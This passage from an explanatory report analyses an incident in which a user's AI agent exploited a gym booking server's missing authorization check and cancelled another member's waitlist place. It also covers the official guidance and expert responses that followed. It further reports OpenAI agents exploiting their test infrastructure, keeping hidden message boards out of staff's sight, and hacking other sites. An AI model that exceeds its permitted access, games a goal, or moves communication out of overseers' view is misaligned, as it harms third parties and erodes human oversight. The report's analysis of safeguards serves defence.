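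HackerOne's *Submission to Horizon 2 Consultation* (2025) made the same complaint to the government, saying that good-faith researchers risk prosecution even when they cause no harm and that whistleblower laws do not clearly apply to them. HackerOne runs programs that pay people for finding flaws, so it benefits when more organisations invite reports of flaws. Its description of the Code is nevertheless consistent with the text, since Part 10.7 specifically exempts only officials such as intelligence and defence staff.

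HackerOne asked for a defence with criteria such as no intent to harm, no removal of data from the system, and prompt reporting. It noted that Belgium has passed such a law and that the US Department of Justice has promised not to prosecute good-faith research under the main federal hacking statute. Bird might meet the criteria on intent and promptness, though copying a member's identifier into a chat could count as taking data. The criteria do not expressly exclude someone who has changed a stranger's record. A legislator might add that exclusion, since a tester can usually demonstrate the flaw with two accounts of their own.

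For now, the most reliable protection is permission from the organisation that runs the system. A company can publish a policy that authorises people to carry out certain tests, but someone who misunderstands its limits may still be at risk. Researchers at the University of New South Wales warned that a person could commit a crime while believing they were taking part in such a testing program, according to iTnews' *UNSW calls on government to protect bug bounty hunters*. Nobody has reported that Bird's gym or its provider had such a policy, and a typical one would not have permitted the cancellation anyway.

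The government's current cyber security plan, the Department of Home Affairs' *Horizon 2 Action Plan* (2026), includes a toolkit to help large businesses write disclosure policies, according to techpartner.news' *Govt rolls out action plan for next phase of cyber strategy*. That could lead more companies to give clear permission. But the toolkit cannot by itself create a defence to a criminal charge, and it may not be meant for a small booking company.

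Bird's email could therefore have been used as evidence against him if it admitted the cancellation. It would also have supported his account that he had not wanted the cancellation and had tried to put things right. Federal prosecutors consider whether a case is in the public interest as well as whether they can prove it. The slight harm and the voluntary report would both weigh against a charge.

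### Legal proceedings

The August reports that discuss liability, by The Next Web, Tiarsmith and Jungco, mention no charge, lawsuit or regulator's inquiry over the cancellation. A case would normally require a complaint, and the displaced member may not know what happened.

Victorian prosecutors generally have 12 months to bring a summary charge. If the cancellation happened in April 2026, the deadline for a charge under section 247G is April 2027. The federal offences have no such limit because their maximum sentences are long enough to exempt them.

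## How did authorities and experts respond?

The day after ABC's report, the Australian Signals Directorate published a notice about the gym booking. The directorate said the agent had pursued its user's goal in a way he had not intended, and advised people to approve their agents' actions. Experts disagreed about whether the agent or the booking software was the bigger problem. The federal government's later measures on AI incidents were a response to a different case, in which an OpenAI model hacked a government website.

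### The Directorate's notice

The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described the incident as an example of "goal misalignment and unintended behaviour". It pointed specifically to specification gaming, in which an agent finds a shortcut or loophole that technically achieves a goal but conflicts with what the user wanted. It added that ambiguous instructions, poorly enforced boundaries and weak software can make unsafe actions more likely. All three were present in Melbourne, where Bird's question about the waitlist could be read as a request and the gym's server neither enforced the booking window nor protected other members' places.

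The term "specification gaming" only roughly describes what the agent did. The cancellation went against Bird's wishes, but it didn't achieve his goal either, since he had asked about first place and ended up third. Booking beyond the window would have helped him get into classes, and no published message shows him objecting to it. In that case the agent got round the gym's rule rather than defeating its user's intention. The Directorate's broader phrase, "unintended behaviour", fits the cancellation better.

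The notice advises individuals to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and not to give them broad access or decision-making authority. The advice about low-risk tasks would not have stopped Bird, because booking a gym class seems very low-risk. The Directorate also recommends that a person review, approve and monitor an agent's actions, particularly when it deals with outside services or may affect other users. This advice would have applied from the start, because a gym waitlist involves both an outside service and other users.

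To follow this advice, Bird would have needed to set an approval rule before he knew the agent would do anything that required one. He could have let it look up classes freely but required it to ask before changing any booking. Such a rule works best as a setting in the software that carries out the agent's actions, because a model can misjudge whether a written instruction applies. Bird's agent described the cancellation as a test, so it might have decided that a written rule about changing bookings didn't apply.

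The Directorate warned companies running online services that agents might find and exploit flaws "at speed and scale", and said defenders can use AI too. It told software developers to scan their products for vulnerabilities and to adopt "appropriate authentication processes" for users. That last recommendation does not address the fault in this case, which was in authorization, not the login.

The Directorate also referred organisations to its guidance on attacks that use AI. The version for large organisations, *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), came out on 6 July. It covers malicious actors who use AI to find flaws, develop exploits within hours and attack many victims at once. Bird's case was different because he was a paying customer and his agent needed only one simple flaw, though booking companies still have reason to prepare for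 the attacks the guidance describes.

### The guidance behind the notice

The diagnosis in the notice comes from *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies published it in May, too late for Bird to consult before the cancellation. They wrote it for organisations that build, sell or run AI agents, but much of the advice also applies to Bird's situation as a private user.

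The agencies illustrate specification gaming with an agent told to keep a system running as much as possible. The agent turns off security updates because they require restarts, which keeps the system running but makes it easier to attack.

The agencies recommend that the designer or operator, not the agent, decide in advance which actions need human approval. As far as the published accounts show, no rule required Bird's agent to ask before it changed a booking.

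The agencies also suggest sorting an agent's possible actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and giving it explicit "do-not-do" rules. For an agent that books gym classes, the result might look like this:

| Action | Whom it affects | Can the user undo it? | Suitable rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up class times | Nobody | There is nothing to undo | Allow |
| Book the user into a class with free places | Mainly the user | Yes, by cancelling | Allow |
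| Cancel the user's own waitlist entry | The user | No, rejoining puts them at the back | Ask first |
| Change another member's booking | A stranger | No | Forbid |

The agencies want agents to stop and refer unforeseen cases to a person, as Bird's agent could have done when it suspected the flaw.

Another recommendation is to give an agent only the access its task requires. This would have helped less than it might seem, because the agent apparently had only an ordinary member's login, and the server let it do things that no member should be able to do. Bird could have restricted the agent further by limiting it to the gym's web page, which presumably had no button for cancelling another person's place.

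The agencies also recommend checking identity and authorization for every request. Their advice concerns systems that include AI agents, and their example is a customer support agent that keeps relying on permissions it was granted at startup. The gym's booking server needed the same check for cancellations.

Before adopting an agent for a repetitive task, organisations should consider whether something simpler would do. In Bird's case, a short script could have booked a class as soon as bookings opened. It could not have decided to test the system on another member, though the gym's terms might have prohibited booking by either script or agent.

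### How the incident databases recorded it

The OECD monitor classifies the event as an "AI incident", meaning that harm occurred, rather than a "hazard", where harm was only possible. The stated reason is harm to a community, because Bird's unfair access to classes could deny other members access. The entry also lists economic or property harm and reputational harm, and identifies consumers and business as the affected groups.

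The entry lists a lot of harm for one lost place in a queue. It is hard to see which business's reputation suffered, since nobody has named the gym or the software provider. The AI-generated reasoning is also inconsistent, because the entry first states that the misuse "can indirectly harm" other users and then that the use of AI "directly led" to the harm. The entry attributes the harm to the system's "use" and "misuse" without identifying who misused it.

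Entry 1642 in the AI Incident Database names Anthropic and Peter Steinberger, OpenClaw's creator, as alleged developers of the AI system and Bird as the person who deployed it. It lists the harmed parties as the displaced member, OpenClaw users and users of AI agents in general, but does not explain how the incident harmed the last two groups.

The software provider has no role in that account, although the missing check in its software made the cancellation possible. The software appears only in a list of "implicated AI systems", though nobody has suggested that it uses AI. The provider was probably left out because the form has places for those who develop or deploy AI, but none for the maker of an ordinary program that an agent exploits. Anyone who relied on the entry to assign blame would overlook the provider, which is one of the main candidates.

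The database also lists similar incidents, which it finds by comparing texts. For the gym case, it listed a program that automatically dismissed an employee, Amazon's experimental hiring tool, and defamation through autocomplete. None closely resembles an agent tampering with a stranger's booking, perhaps partly because this kind of incident is new. Each event gets one entry however serious it is, so the number of entries is a poor measure of how much harm AI agents cause.

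### What the experts thought had failed

Niusha Shafiabady, who heads the IT discipline at Australian Catholic University, told ACS that the case was a "textbook alignment failure". She said Bird asked for a booking, and the agent took the goal literally, found a flaw, exploited it and then removed another user. Her account leaves out Bird's question about the waitlist, which gave the agent a reason to remove somebody. If Bird asked whether a move was possible, an agent taking the question literally would have answered it without removing anyone.

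Shafiabady also criticised OpenClaw for giving a model tools and access to APIs "without strong guardrails". Steinberger replied that the same thing could happen with "any harness", meaning any software that connects a model to tools. He called the case "pretty fun". He has an interest in defending OpenClaw, but his point is compatible with hers, because another harness with the same access and no approval step would leave the same choice to the model. Aikido's recreation used only OpenClaw, so it cannot show whether another harness would have done better.

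Shafiabady criticised the agent but thought the "real risk" was "fragile infrastructure". She said AI had not created the vulnerability, only found it faster than a human would. She was right about where the flaw came from. Her comparison with humans is harder to support, since nobody knows whether a member had found the flaw earlier, and a competent tester with two accounts could have found it quickly. The agent made a difference by probing the booking system for faults at all, which people who want a morning class seldom do and which Bird's task did not require.

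Andrew Kay, an engineering director at the security company Illumio, gave the explanation that best fits the facts. He called the user's goal the trigger, the AI's autonomy the accelerant and the broken authorization the vulnerability. On the published account, all three were necessary for the cancellation. The agent would have had no reason to touch the waitlist without Bird's request, Bird could have refused the cancellation if the agent had needed his approval, and the server would have rejected it if it had checked authorization properly.

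Kay went too far when he added that robust security systems should have guarded against all three. A gym cannot control what its members want or how much freedom they give the programs on their own devices. It can insist on software that rejects improper requests, which protects members from both dishonest people and overeager agents. Illumio sells products for containing breaches, so Kay benefits when companies want more controls. Still, the chat supports his view that security cannot depend "solely on whether an AI understands what is appropriate", because Bird's agent made the cancellation before it explained, quite well, why doing so was wrong.

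Schneier concluded more broadly that AIs will find and exploit any vulnerability in anything, so defences must improve very fast. One elementary flaw in a gym's software is weak evidence for such a broad claim, and even in Aikido's recreation, the agent did not exploit the cancellation flaw in most runs. The summer's security tests offer stronger support, because OpenAI's models exploited a previously unknown flaw, though they were working on a hacking exercise. Even a weaker version of Schneier's claim would give a booking company reason to improve its defences very fast, because if thousands of members use agents, only one agent has to try the flaw.

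A reader of Schneier's blog, Brent W, expected the number of such flaws to grow as well. He described a family friend with no background in software who was building his own website to manage holiday rentals. He argued that more people will make such sites and will not keep them secure. If he is right, agents will encounter more systems like the gym's while they get better at finding the flaws.

The commentator Andrew Curran disagreed with those who called the agent misaligned and said it was aligned with its user. His view has some support, since the agent tried to get Bird what he wanted and told him what it had done. The May guidance warns that some agents may conceal vulnerabilities they discover, but this one reported the flaw in the same message as the cancellation. Bird described the agent as helpful.

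However, Bird asked the agent to reverse the cancellation as soon as he heard about it. The agent was aligned with his aim of moving up the queue, but it had misjudged what he would accept to get there. Curran's reading also shows why alignment with the user is not enough, because the displaced member would have lost the place even if Bird had been delighted.

In *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* (Tuquero, 2026), Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University said that developers train language models to follow users' instructions, which can conflict with other expectations, such as not hacking into systems. His colleague Vincent Conitzer said that some agents are trained to be very persistent and sometimes look for ways to cheat when a task is impossible. The waitlist request may have been such a task. If the booking system had no legitimate way to move a member from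 fourth to first, the agent could either say so or break a rule.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, compared such agents to a chess program that beats him: he may not like it, but the program is only pursuing its objectives. The comparison helps dispel the idea that the agents are conscious or malicious. It is limited here because a chess program normally plays on a board that rejects illegal moves, while the gym's server accepted an unauthorized request.

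### Why a small event drew wide coverage

The press covered the gym story in the context of recent disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Engadget introduced it on 10 August as "just the latest story of an AI agent going rogue". One of the most prominent earlier cases was the July attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Days before ABC's report, OpenAI revealed at the Black Hat security conference that its agents had spent weeks exploiting its testing infrastructure and had left each other messages on an improvised board, according to Axios. OpenAI staff wiped the board without knowing it existed, and within two days the agents had found another way to communicate. Outside investigators found about 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages in a week, according to Tuquero. Axios presented the gym case as a much less sophisticated product of the same persistence.

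Bird's errand was also much easier to picture than an attack on testing infrastructure. The BBC's report, which SigmaLive republished as *AI agent hacks gym to secure pilates class spot*, begins with the familiar race against strangers for a place at a popular event. ABC's headline also called the incident the "first known Australian autonomous cyber attack".

Kay found the timing of the AI companies' disclosures "convenient and concerning". He thought the disclosures were responsible and necessary, but that they also advertised what the models could do. This suspicion applies less to the gym story, which came from a user and the ABC.

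Bird's agent was doing an everyday task using software that anyone could install, and the only known harm was that someone lost a place in a queue. OpenAI's models were taking a test of their hacking ability and broke into another company's systems to get the solution.

On 24 July, in a statement about OpenAI's earlier test, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) stressed that OpenAI had intentionally left off safeguards that normally restrict risky cyber activity, so the test did "not reflect normal deployment conditions". Eighteen days later, the same agency wrote about an agent that had overstepped in everyday use. The harm was much smaller, but no special test conditions explained it, which makes the July statement less reassuring.

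### What followed by December 2026

In his remarks to ACS, Steinberger did not announce any change to OpenClaw in response to the case. The Directorate promised further guidance to help individuals use AI securely, whereas the May guidance addresses organisations.

The federal government also reviewed how it handles AI incidents, but a different incident prompted that review. The executive summary of the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* identifies the trigger as an OpenAI incident affecting Services Australia, the agency that delivers welfare and health payments, and does not mention Bird's agent. CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model had bypassed safeguards during training and hacked a government health statistics website.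 In late September the government ordered its departments to urgently review the security of outdated computer systems, but the order does not cover a private company that sells booking software.

The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations in November. One was to consider making it mandatory to report AI safety incidents, including "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents", within a set time. *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (EconoTimes, 2026) points out that this created no new duty and set no start date. *Australia Moves to Tighten AI Oversight After OpenAI Security Incident* (Ofonagoro, 2026) also noted open questions about incident reporting and the accountability of developers.

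The cancellation at Bird's gym could fall within that wording, but a reporting rule might still miss a case like it. The review mainly concerns what AI companies tell the government, and it criticises OpenAI for disclosing its incident too slowly. Anthropic may not have known what its model did in Melbourne until journalists asked, and it would have had nothing to report unless its own monitoring had picked up the conversation. Bird knew, and so did the software provider if his email arrived. A rule that covered them would need a threshold for seriousness, and one lost waitlist place would probably fall below it.
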